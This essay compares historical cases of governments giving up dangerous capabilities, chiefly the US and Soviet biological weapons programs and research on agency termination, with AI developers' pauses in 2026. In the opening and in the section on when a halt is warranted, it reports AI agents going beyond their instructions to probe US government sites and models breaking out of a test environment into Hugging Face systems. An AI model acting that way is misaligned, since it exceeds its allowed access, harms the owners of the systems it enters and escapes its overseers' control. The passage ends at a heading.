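# When organizations give up dangerous capabilities they have built: historical cases and what they suggest about AI developers

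## What counts as giving up a capability, and why it is rare

A dangerous capability is a weapon, product, technique or system whose use, loss or accident could severely harm people outside the organization that holds it. Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes given up such capabilities after building them. Others kept theirs, or promised to stop and carried on. In 2026, the reasons for this difference became a practical question for artificial intelligence. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had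 both called for a slowdown, while President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The history of other dangerous programs can help us judge whether such companies could stop for good, or even for long.

The AI models at issue are frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A developer produces one in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model so that its output comes closer to what the developer wants. The model is first trained to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a good score. A developer can interrupt a run, save the numbers and resume from the same point, so a halt in training is unusually easy to reverse.

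### Termination, pause and restricted release

Termination here means ending a capability with no plan to resume it and removing the means to use it, such as stockpiles, plants, data or staff. South Africa did this when it dismantled its nuclear bombs at the start of the 1990s. Political scientists usually define termination more broadly. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* adopts Garry Brewer and Peter deLeon's definition, which requires only the "deliberate conclusion or cessation" of some government function, program, policy or organization. A ministry could meet that definition by ending a weapons program while keeping the stockpile.

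A pause is a halt that an organization intends to lift on a set date or when a condition is met. OpenAI's halt of September 2026 was a pause, since the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In a restricted release, the owner keeps the capability and limits who may use it. Anthropic reserved Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, for selected organizations. It released a safer version in June 2026, which an Anthropic manager described to Axios as a "deliberately more conservative" launch in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguished these measures from stopping, which news coverage tends not to do. It reported that both companies were holding some models back and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

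Even an organization that really gives up a capability keeps something that would make a return easier, such as material, knowledge, staff or a permitted line of research. How much of this residual capability remains can vary widely, as two science agencies of the US Interior Department show. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, dismissed its staff and ended most of its functions. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), and a later government that wanted the Bureau back would have had to replace them. The same Congress abolished the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, according to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002). A government that wanted to restore the Service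 could have drawn on the biologists still working there.

### Why ending a program is hard

Research on how governments end policies and programs dates largely from the 1970s. Eugene Bardach, who edited a set of essays on the subject in 1976, called termination "exceedingly difficult" and thought that governments rarely try it and rarely succeed. In Bardach's account, programs end with either a bang or a whimper. The whimper is a long decline in resources. The bang, which is more common, comes after a long political struggle, when new people take power and end the program in a single decision. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, described termination as emotionally unpalatable as well as politically difficult, and gave six reasons why public bodies and policies last so long.

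Birchall, in *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, sets out deLeon's six obstacles to ending a program, with cases from later research. One obstacle is financial. Strictly, sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered) should not affect a decision about the future. But officials who end a program turn that spending into a visible loss and admit, in effect, that somebody was wrong to start it. They may also have to pay for a replacement or for the ending itself. When public utilities in the US Pacific Northwest canceled planned nuclear power stations, they saved money in the short term but still owed the bondholders. Forecasters expected electricity rates to rise by 700 to 800 percent to cover the debt.

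DeLeon also pointed to coalitions against termination. A capability's constituency is the people inside and outside the organization whose jobs, budgets or standing depend on it. Each of them knows they stand to lose a great deal. The public gains when a dangerous program ends, but the gain is a slightly lower chance of a disaster, spread over millions of people, and few of them will push for it. Staff, patients and neighbors of the National Hansen's Disease Center, a US leprosy institution, held off its closure for nearly 50 years, helped by legal proceedings, another of deLeon's obstacles.

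Evidence alone does not settle such contests. Japan kept isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most of them did not need it, partly because leading experts rejected international advice to treat them as outpatients. DeLeon calls this intellectual reluctance, meaning that people with a stake in a program do not like to discover that the thinking behind it is out of date. Founders also often design an organization to outlast a change of government, which makes it harder for their successors to close. And an organization whose purpose disappears can find a new one. After the Salk polio vaccine arrived, the March of Dimes, a charity that had fought polio, turned to other illnesses. A weapons laboratory could similarly take up defense against its own weapon, with the same staff and much of the same equipment.

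Dangerous capabilities bring two difficulties that a leprosy hospital does not. One is secrecy. If only the people who run a program know about it, its supporters can influence the decision about whether to keep it, but its potential opponents cannot. Secrecy also weakens the reward for stopping, because an owner who stops in secret gets no credit and one who announces a stop may not be believed. The other difficulty is fear of rivals, which participants in AI state openly. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, argued that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone, so any pause would have to cover the whole industry. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that argument alongside a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for joint pacing. President Trump made the international version of the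 argument more bluntly, saying that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, attributed program terminations to cost, inefficiency and political ideology, and considered ideology the most important. Officials prefer to cite the other two, so the reason an organization gives for stopping is weak evidence of why it stopped. A change in who holds power may explain more than any new finding about risk.

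### How often public bodies end

Much of the belief that government programs never die comes from Herbert Kaufman's short 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Kaufman checked which of the agencies within US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. He found that 27 of them, or 15 percent, were gone, which implies a starting group of about 180. Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy* interpreted the book as answering yes to the question in its title.

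The method made that answer likely. Comparing the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 misses every agency that opened and closed between those years, and a study of mortality needs to count these short-lived agencies. Many agencies on the 1923 list also carried out core state functions that dated from the founding of the republic. Kaufman acknowledged that the selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

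Lewis avoided the gap by following agencies from their creation. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies, to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions and a few other types. Lewis then recorded whether each agency still existed in each year. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies no longer existed. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

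Lewis then estimated what affected the hazard rate, the chance that an existing agency ends in a given year. The rate was about 67 percent higher under a president from the party opposed to the one in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, presumably because a threatened agency then had fewer powerful defenders. When control of the whole government had switched from one party to the other, the two effects together raised the rate by 236 percent. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

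These results fit Bardach's bang, but hostile successors do not explain every termination. Of 63 federal bodies that date from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, Boin and colleagues found 16 still in existence in 2007. More than half had lasted no longer than 12 years, and 83 percent of those that ended were abolished under a president and Congress of the party that had created them, the Democrats. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work. It also found that the risk is lower when deficits are large, which does not fit well with the idea that governments end programs to save money. Glor (2023) counted programs instead of agencies, and its result is in line with Lewis's. Of 183 innovations that the government of Saskatchewan introduced between 1971 and 1982, 67.8 percent had ended by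 2021.

So public bodies end fairly often, but Lewis's figure overstates how often governments give up the ability to do something. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it vanished with all its functions, but also if its name, place in government and functions changed while staff and some of the work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it set up the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. Many of the 251 would not qualify under the stricter definition of termination, which depends on whether the government gave up the means rather than on whether the agency still exists by name.

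Some legislatures have tried to make it easier to close agencies by making closure the default. Under a sunset law, an agency expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado became the first state to pass one in 1976. Daniels reports that 36 states adopted such laws and that more than 300 state bodies had ended under them by January 1989. Twelve of those states later suspended or repealed their laws, and Florida created more agencies (104) than it closed (90).

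Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint with dangerous technologies is more common than people remember. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons. Such episodes get little attention, and later observers often assume that the technology could never have worked. Maas's correction is fair, but many of his examples were never built, including Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb. Giving up something that already works, as frontier models do, is harder than abandoning an unbuilt weapon, which has no plant to close and few employees to defend it.

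### When a halt is warranted

A useful standard for an AI developer is whether it would halt when warranted, rather than at the first sign of trouble. Halting is warranted once the risk passes the developer's own stated threshold, or once a competent outside assessor finds the risk too high to go on. The leading developers have written such thresholds into frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Some of these policies contain a conditional commitment, a public promise to stop or delay if a stated condition is met.

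The developer is the obvious judge of its own models, since it sees the evidence first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. The company's models had broken out of a test environment and into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a coming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had little way to check.

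An independent evaluator could judge instead, if it has enough access. In September the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. A government agency could also judge, as agencies do for drugs and aircraft, and it could compel rivals to stop at the same time. In 1977 DeLeon proposed giving agencies enough internal incentive to evaluate their own programs and end the deficient ones. Safety policies similarly rely on companies to evaluate and restrain themselves, though a company that depends on selling its next model starts with a strong incentive not to.

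### The questions put to each case

Nine cases, from the US biological weapons program to the AI companies of 2026, allow a comparison on the same points:

- Who made the decision, and could anyone have overruled it?
- What was the capability worth to its owner at the time?
- Was there a substitute, something else that did the job well enough for the owner?
- Who belonged to the constituency, and how hard did they fight?
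- What were rivals doing, or what did the owner believe they were doing?
- What pressure came from outside, whether from other governments, courts, customers or the public?
- Was there verification, meaning checks by outsiders that the capability had in fact gone?
- What did the owner keep?

The cases include failures and reversals as well as successes, because successes alone could not show which of these conditions mattered. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then expanded its program. Biologists paused risky experiments and later resumed them, and some of the technology companies that withdrew facial recognition brought it back.

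## The United States ends its biological weapons program, 1969 to 1975

The United States started work on biological weapons in 1942. The Army developed them at Fort Detrick in Maryland and produced and stored them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker pointed out that the program had reached fruition, after 25 years of effort, just as President Richard Nixon decided to end it. Field trials had succeeded, refrigerated bunkers held filled munitions that the country could have used, and no treaty obliged it to stop.

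### A chemical scandal and a review of both programs

In March 1968, nerve gas from an open-air Army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted over grazing land and killed 3,000 sheep, by Tucker's count. Counts that include injured animals exceed 6,000. The Army was also dumping old chemical munitions at sea. In Vietnam, American forces were spraying herbicides and using tear gas, which many governments thought illegal in war. In July 1969, a nerve gas leak on Okinawa revealed that the United States stored chemical weapons on the island, which Japan wanted back. None of these episodes involved biological weapons, but officials and critics spoke of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject, so anger about the chemical program extended to the biological one.

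On April 30, 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, whose department held the weapons, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate review of the two programs. Laird gave the expected growth of public criticism as his reason in the memorandum, which is published in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Kissinger's staff agreed, and on May 28 Kissinger ordered a study by the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense and foreign policy, found that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on such weapons.

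Laird's own department then delayed the study. The document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* record complaints that the department's contribution was late and an extension of the deadline to October. The Pentagon eventually produced two papers that contradicted each other. In August, while the study was still under way, it halted production of biological agents, so Nixon never had to shut down active production.

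In the summer of 1969, the President's Science Advisory Committee, a body of outside scientists, recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept this advice in October. DuBridge thought the weapons had little military value, because weeks could pass between an enemy's attack and any effect from American retaliation, and nobody could be sure how far the disease would spread. He also wanted a renunciation to be widely publicized, to counter what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

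### The Joint Chiefs stand alone

By November the departments had narrowed the biological question to four options. The government could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating weapons, continue both offensive and defensive research, or do only defensive research. Kissinger told Nixon in a November 17 memorandum that every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) supported the defensive research option. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the memorandum and the minutes of the next day's National Security Council meeting.

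General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He said that they were mainly valuable as a deterrent, that no other non-communist country had such a program, and that agents and delivery systems together cost only $7 million a year. He also said that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. By that estimate, the military could still resume making biological weapons after ending the program, but it would need years instead of a month.

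Wheeler's briefing also included much of the case against keeping the weapons. He said the stocks amounted to pounds, not tons, and gave the country only a "modest ability to retaliate". If an enemy used biological weapons, the United States would have to respond with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. After DuBridge questioned the value of biological retaliation, Wheeler conceded that the Chiefs did not "feel as strongly" about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and said they wanted a minimal defensive program. Laird went further and said that biological weapons had no deterrent value. The meeting lasted less than two hours and also covered chemical weapons, tear gas and a briefing for Congress on Okinawa. Secretary of State William Rogers said there was "not really much disagreement".

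Nixon announced the decision at the White House on November 25. He said the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, confine its biological research to defense, and make plans to dispose of its stocks. He also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

The secret order behind the announcement, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and left the military free to use tear gas and herbicides. Later accounts often overstate what Nixon gave up. The order did not stop "all research", as the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) claims, or end offensive chemical programs, as Wampler's introduction claims.

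### Why Nixon could agree

Kissinger recalled in January 1970 that the government had decided, "with JCS endorsement", that nuclear weapons would serve better than biological weapons for strategic attack. Having this substitute explains why the loss of biological weapons was tolerable, but not why the United States gave them up when it did. It had already possessed a large nuclear arsenal for well over a decade, and the biological program had kept growing during that time.

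Support for the program was also weak. Its budget was small, and its one production plant, Pine Bluff, made other things, including riot control agents, so the workers' jobs did not depend only on biological weapons. The Chiefs defended the program mainly as a cheap option that they would rather not lose. Nixon expected the Armed Services Committees to object, but the government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* of November 1970 shows that Congress as a whole was moving toward tighter restrictions. A law approved on November 19, 1969, the day after the Council met, restricted open-air testing, transport, procurement and disposal of biological and lethal chemical agents.

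Public disgust better explains the timing. It prompted Laird's request, and it gave Nixon something to gain from a dramatic announcement. Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson "couldn't have gotten" such a result. The presidency had also just changed parties, which Lewis found makes government agencies more likely to be terminated. Nixon had no stake in defending what the previous two administrations had built.

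Laird also wanted to protect the chemical weapons program, a motive well documented in the minutes. He complained to the Council that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, and that the country was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. Giving up biological weapons, which the military valued less, might save the chemical ones. Tucker suggests that Nixon also hoped to deflect criticism of the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and the exemptions in the order are consistent with this. If the plan was to protect chemical weapons, it only partly worked. Mauroni, who regrets the outcome, writes that Congress and others continued to treat biological and chemical weapons as a single issue, and that this set back the modernization of chemical weapons.

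Some historians think the United States also acted out of fear that other countries would copy its program. A cheap weapon that could kill on a large scale would be worth more to a poor country than to the United States, which could already afford nuclear weapons. Tucker finds it plausible that defense planners worried about a "poor man's atomic bomb" and that Nixon was trying to persuade other governments that biological weapons were not worth the effort. The argument is good, but there is little evidence that it influenced Nixon. The minutes of the November 18 meeting do not show anyone raising it, and Kissinger did not list it among the arguments in the previous day's memorandum.

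Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls this demonstrably false. The Army's trials had shown fairly predictable results, and none of the agents in the arsenal passed from person to person. Still, Nixon may well have believed it. Kissinger's memorandum had listed uncertainty about controlling the weapons among the arguments against them, and DuBridge had told the Council much the same. Nixon opened the meeting by calling the subject one "about which we have little real knowledge".

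In its *Preface* to the official documents, the State Department's Office of the Historian describes Nixon and Kissinger as sometimes reluctant supporters of arms control who mostly accepted proposals on which the bureaucracies already agreed. The biological weapons decision fits that description. Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs, but they had stopped objecting before the meeting ended.

### Matthew Meselson and the toxin gap

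Many accounts give much of the credit to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons for six years. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson describes visiting Fort Detrick in 1963 as a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. An officer told him that the Army made biological agents because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a cheap strategic weapon was the last thing the United States should want to introduce. He later encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation.

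Meselson also had unusual access to Kissinger, a friend from Harvard. When they ran into each other at the Boston airport after the 1968 election, Kissinger asked what to do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger reportedly passed on to Nixon. The Meselson Archive lists Kissinger's letter of thanks for the book, dated June 23, 1969, which supports the account of the gift.

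Meselson gave Kissinger good arguments, and the scientists' petition added to the criticism that worried Laird, but the decision would probably have come without Meselson. Laird asked for the review on his own department's behalf, the government's science advisers reached the same conclusion as Meselson, and by November nearly every agency agreed. An outside group wanted a very comprehensive study and debate before the administration announced a position, according to an August 25 letter to Kissinger (Meselson Archive, 1969), but the administration kept its deliberations secret until it was ready to announce one.

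Meselson's influence is easier to see in the dispute that followed over toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon's announcement had not mentioned them. A toxin does not multiply in its victim as a germ does, so it acts like a chemical weapon, but at the time the military could make useful quantities only by biological means. Army scientists used this ambiguity to rewrite their research proposals around toxins. The *New York Times* soon reported that agencies disagreed over whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons. On December 31 Kissinger ordered a second study.

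Officials met in the White House Situation Room on January 29, 1970, to consider three options for toxins. The government could keep the right to make any toxin, keep it only for toxins made by chemical synthesis, or limit itself to defensive research. The existing stocks provided only a "token military capability", according to the paper before them, but Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, did not want to rule anything out. Toxins might "prove to be the best thing we have", he said. Kissinger asked whether keeping all toxins would not nullify the president's decision. Vincent McRae of the White House science office warned of returning to biological production "by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, who ran the government's overseas information agency, thought that using biological laboratories to make toxins would weaken the entire effect of Nixon's statement.

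Kissinger leaned toward allowing chemically made toxins. By Meselson's account, Laird agreed, the Joint Chiefs wanted no limits and the State Department wanted a complete ban. At his Florida retreat in February, Nixon decided to give up all toxins, however they were made, after aides had spent the evening looking for a paper by Meselson on the subject. The White House announced the decision on February 14. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only section of the paper that had mattered to Nixon was the one on the president's authority and credibility. That section included a question from a newspaper editorial about how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism.

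This is one participant's memory, more than 50 years on, of what another participant told him. The minutes of January 29 also show officials making the credibility argument two weeks before the decision. Meselson's paper probably helped Nixon to choose a full ban over Kissinger's compromise, but several officials already leaned that way. The public promise of November was a major reason for the full ban, because any exception now looked like cheating.

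### Destruction without outside checks

The Army carried out most of the order. By late January 1970, research at Fort Detrick had fallen by about a third and its staff by about 15 percent. The military destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years. In 1971 Pine Bluff's biological plant passed to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which turned it into a center for toxicology. Fort Detrick took on cancer research, which gave its scientists other work and presumably reduced their resistance.

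No outside inspector checked any of this. Nixon's order provided for an annual review by a committee of senior officials from the same government. In 1975 a Senate committee investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies, led by Frank Church, revealed that the CIA had kept a small store in violation of the ban. Wampler writes that the store held germs and toxins and could have sickened or killed millions of people. The hearings focused on about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that had been kept in a CIA laboratory for five years. Richard Helms, the agency's director at the time of the ban, testified that he had told subordinates to get rid of it.

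Helms almost certainly understood the policy, since he had briefed the Council on November 18 and his post was on the distribution list for Nixon's order. Yet a subordinate kept the toxin, and the public learned of it only because senators were investigating the CIA for other reasons. A president who sincerely decides to end a program may still not know whether every part of the government has complied.

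The order also allowed a good deal of biological research, including work on "offensive aspects" of biological agents where that was necessary to design defenses. At the January 1970 meeting Kissinger asked whether another country could tell that the United States was doing only defensive work. Vannoy answered that it could not without "fairly full inspection". Kissinger then asked what announcing such a limit would accomplish. McRae replied that the military would not develop delivery systems such as spray tanks, but agreed that all research and development short of engineering development would still be allowed. Nixon seems to have welcomed this leeway. He had suggested to the Council that the military move some programs to the health department and "still get all the information you need", saying this would relax the scientists.

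The United States therefore kept considerable capability, in people as well as knowledge. Bill Patrick, who had headed product development for the weapons program, stayed on at Fort Detrick in defensive work, according to *Germs*, a 2001 history by three *New York Times* journalists. Defensive work carried its own risks. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax that killed five Americans, and the FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. Wampler cites a report that the powder closely resembled what the Army had made before 1969. Secrecy around the permitted research also fed Soviet suspicions that the United States had never stopped its weapons program. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 ban that provided for no inspections, then secretly expanded its own program.

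### The chemical stockpile, kept until 2023

The chemical weapons that Laird wanted to protect lasted much longer. At the November meeting, DuBridge proposed announcing the destruction of dangerous chemicals, and Laird replied that burning them would take three years. The government kept most of the stockpile. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production. George H. W. Bush then canceled the offensive program, expecting a global ban.

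In 1985, Congress ordered the Army to destroy its older chemical weapons by 1994. The Army expected to spend about $2 billion but spent roughly $40 billion destroying more than 30,000 tons of chemical agent. It finished on July 7, 2023, at a depot in Kentucky. Communities near the depots fought plans for incinerators, and Congress barred the Army from moving the weapons across state lines, so each storage site needed its own destruction plant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors verified the destruction.

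Much of the difference came from scale. In 1969 the biological arsenal was small enough for the Army to destroy within a few years, and few people depended on it. The chemical arsenal had military backing and contained thousands of tons of material. The government decided to keep it, and a later generation spent almost four decades cleaning it up.

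## The Soviet Union signs a ban and expands its program

Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty in July 1969 to ban them everywhere. Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft that November, when he renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, dropped its opposition in 1971, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of the country's program a few months before the signing. The Soviet Union was already violating the Convention when it came into force in March 1975, and continued to do so until the country collapsed.

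### A treaty without inspectors

The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and requires members to destroy what they have or divert it to peaceful use. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions while negotiating the final text. Their removal left room for the defensive research that Nixon had kept, and for much other work. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

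Members later tried to close this gap. In 1992 VEREX, a group of government experts, began to study whether any technical measures could show that a country was making or keeping biological agents without a peaceful reason. Negotiators then spent years on a protocol to strengthen the Convention. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that the United States rejected the draft and the negotiations themselves in 2001, which few governments had expected. Members still send each other annual declarations about their biological work, but no inspectorate checks them.

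Without inspectors, cheating carried little risk, though inspectors might not have found everything, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much alike. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted better relations with Washington and could sign the treaty without giving anything up. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, lists the good chance of keeping the program secret among six factors behind the decision to expand it.

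### The scientists and the generals

The Soviet government's records of the decision remain classified. Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote the standard history of the program, relied heavily on interviews with its former scientists, who were not cleared to know what the leadership discussed. The book's account of the motives is therefore partly a reconstruction.

The original Soviet biological weapons program dated from 1928. By the late 1960s it was small and stagnant, and some Defense Ministry officials thought the country's growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary. That argument prevailed in Washington but lost in Moscow, largely because of two men. Yefim Smirnov, the general who had run the military's program since 1954, believed in the weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant chemist who also had a career in the Communist Party, seems to have cared mainly about biology.

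Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov wanted money for the new technique of genetic engineering and judged that the leadership would pay for it only as a weapon. "Nobody would give us money for medicine", he reportedly said, though Zilinskas warns the remark may be apocryphal. When the American program ended, weapons scientists at Fort Detrick could move to cancer research. Soviet biologists had an incentive to move from civilian research to weapons work, so the program gained supporters who had no particular interest in weapons.

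The generals had their own reasons to expand the program. They believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and they habitually copied new American technology. They were also preparing for a possible war with China, whose population was much larger. Former program scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the weapons might have been used against China, or against Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange. The second use seems doubtful, because Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the military built could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as targets.

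Hardly anyone was in a position to object. Brezhnev's Politburo left military matters to the Defense Ministry, and very few officials had access to the biological program, which was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Nixon's review had asked for the views of diplomats, intelligence officers and scientists with no stake in the weapons, and most of them wanted to give the weapons up. Most of their Soviet counterparts did not know the program existed. The secrecy did have a military drawback, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

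### Whether Nixon's decision moved Moscow

Former Soviet weapons scientists described compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same. American agencies had helped to spread this idea. From 1965 the FBI and the Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. Even after November 1969 they used a double agent to pass messages claiming that a secret offensive program continued. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

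How much harm the operation did is disputed, and Leitenberg's emphasis has shifted. In their 2012 history, he and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The operation does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but these date from long after the decision.

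The later view seems more likely. Soviet intelligence never found a site that could have housed the supposed American program. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known that the United States had stopped, but had little reason to correct the generals. Ordinary scientists and some officers may have sincerely believed that they were catching up. The program's sponsors mostly found the belief useful, and it was hard to disprove because the United States had kept its defensive research and invited few outsiders to look. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured the former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

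Nixon's decision made a separate treaty on biological weapons practical, and Moscow eventually signed it. The decision may also have briefly helped Soviet skeptics, who could point out that the Americans had found the weapons useless. But there is no sign that it reduced the Soviet program, which grew enormously after the United States stopped. There is also no good evidence that American restraint caused this growth. If Nixon had kept the weapons, genetic engineering would still have been attractive, scientists would still have needed money, and generals would still have feared falling behind, probably even more. The Soviet Union did not disarm in return, but the United States had given up weapons that its own military barely wanted.

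### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make drugs and food supplements, which offered a cover for the expanded program. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that secretly answered to a directorate of the General Staff. Its institutes did produce medicines and vaccines, which made the cover convincing. Other parts of the program belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health.

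Estimates of the program's size vary because researchers count different things. Leitenberg puts the whole program at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives Biopreparat alone about 40 facilities, but also estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in a network of only 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. That total presumably includes many people who never worked on weapons, since the guide reports that staff were split about evenly between new weapons and cures. A companion FAS page counts only 1,000 to 2,000 scientists as experts on deadly pathogens.

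Even by the low figures, the Soviet program was far larger than the American one. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start mass production ahead of a major war. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of being ordered to.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials again blamed the meat. The Convention gave the United States no right to send investigators. The program continued after the accident, and the government moved anthrax production to a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

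Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had campaigned against the American program, examined the Soviet account in the 1980s and found it plausible. When he was able to take a team to the city in 1992, they worked out where the victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979 and was by then president of Russia, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson was capable and well connected, but he had been wrong about the most important case for years because he could not visit the site.

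Western governments learned more from people who left the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. According to FAS, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention in 1984, so its analysts had correctly suspected a program but badly underestimated its size.

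Kanatjan Alibekov, later Ken Alibek, who had been the second most senior official at Biopreparat, defected in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and a program that involved nearly every important government institution. His account broadly matches Pasechnik's, but it is still disputed whether the Soviet Union had biological warheads for long-range missiles. FAS lists such missiles among the means of delivery, while Leitenberg found no evidence of an intercontinental warhead.

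### Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the failed inspections

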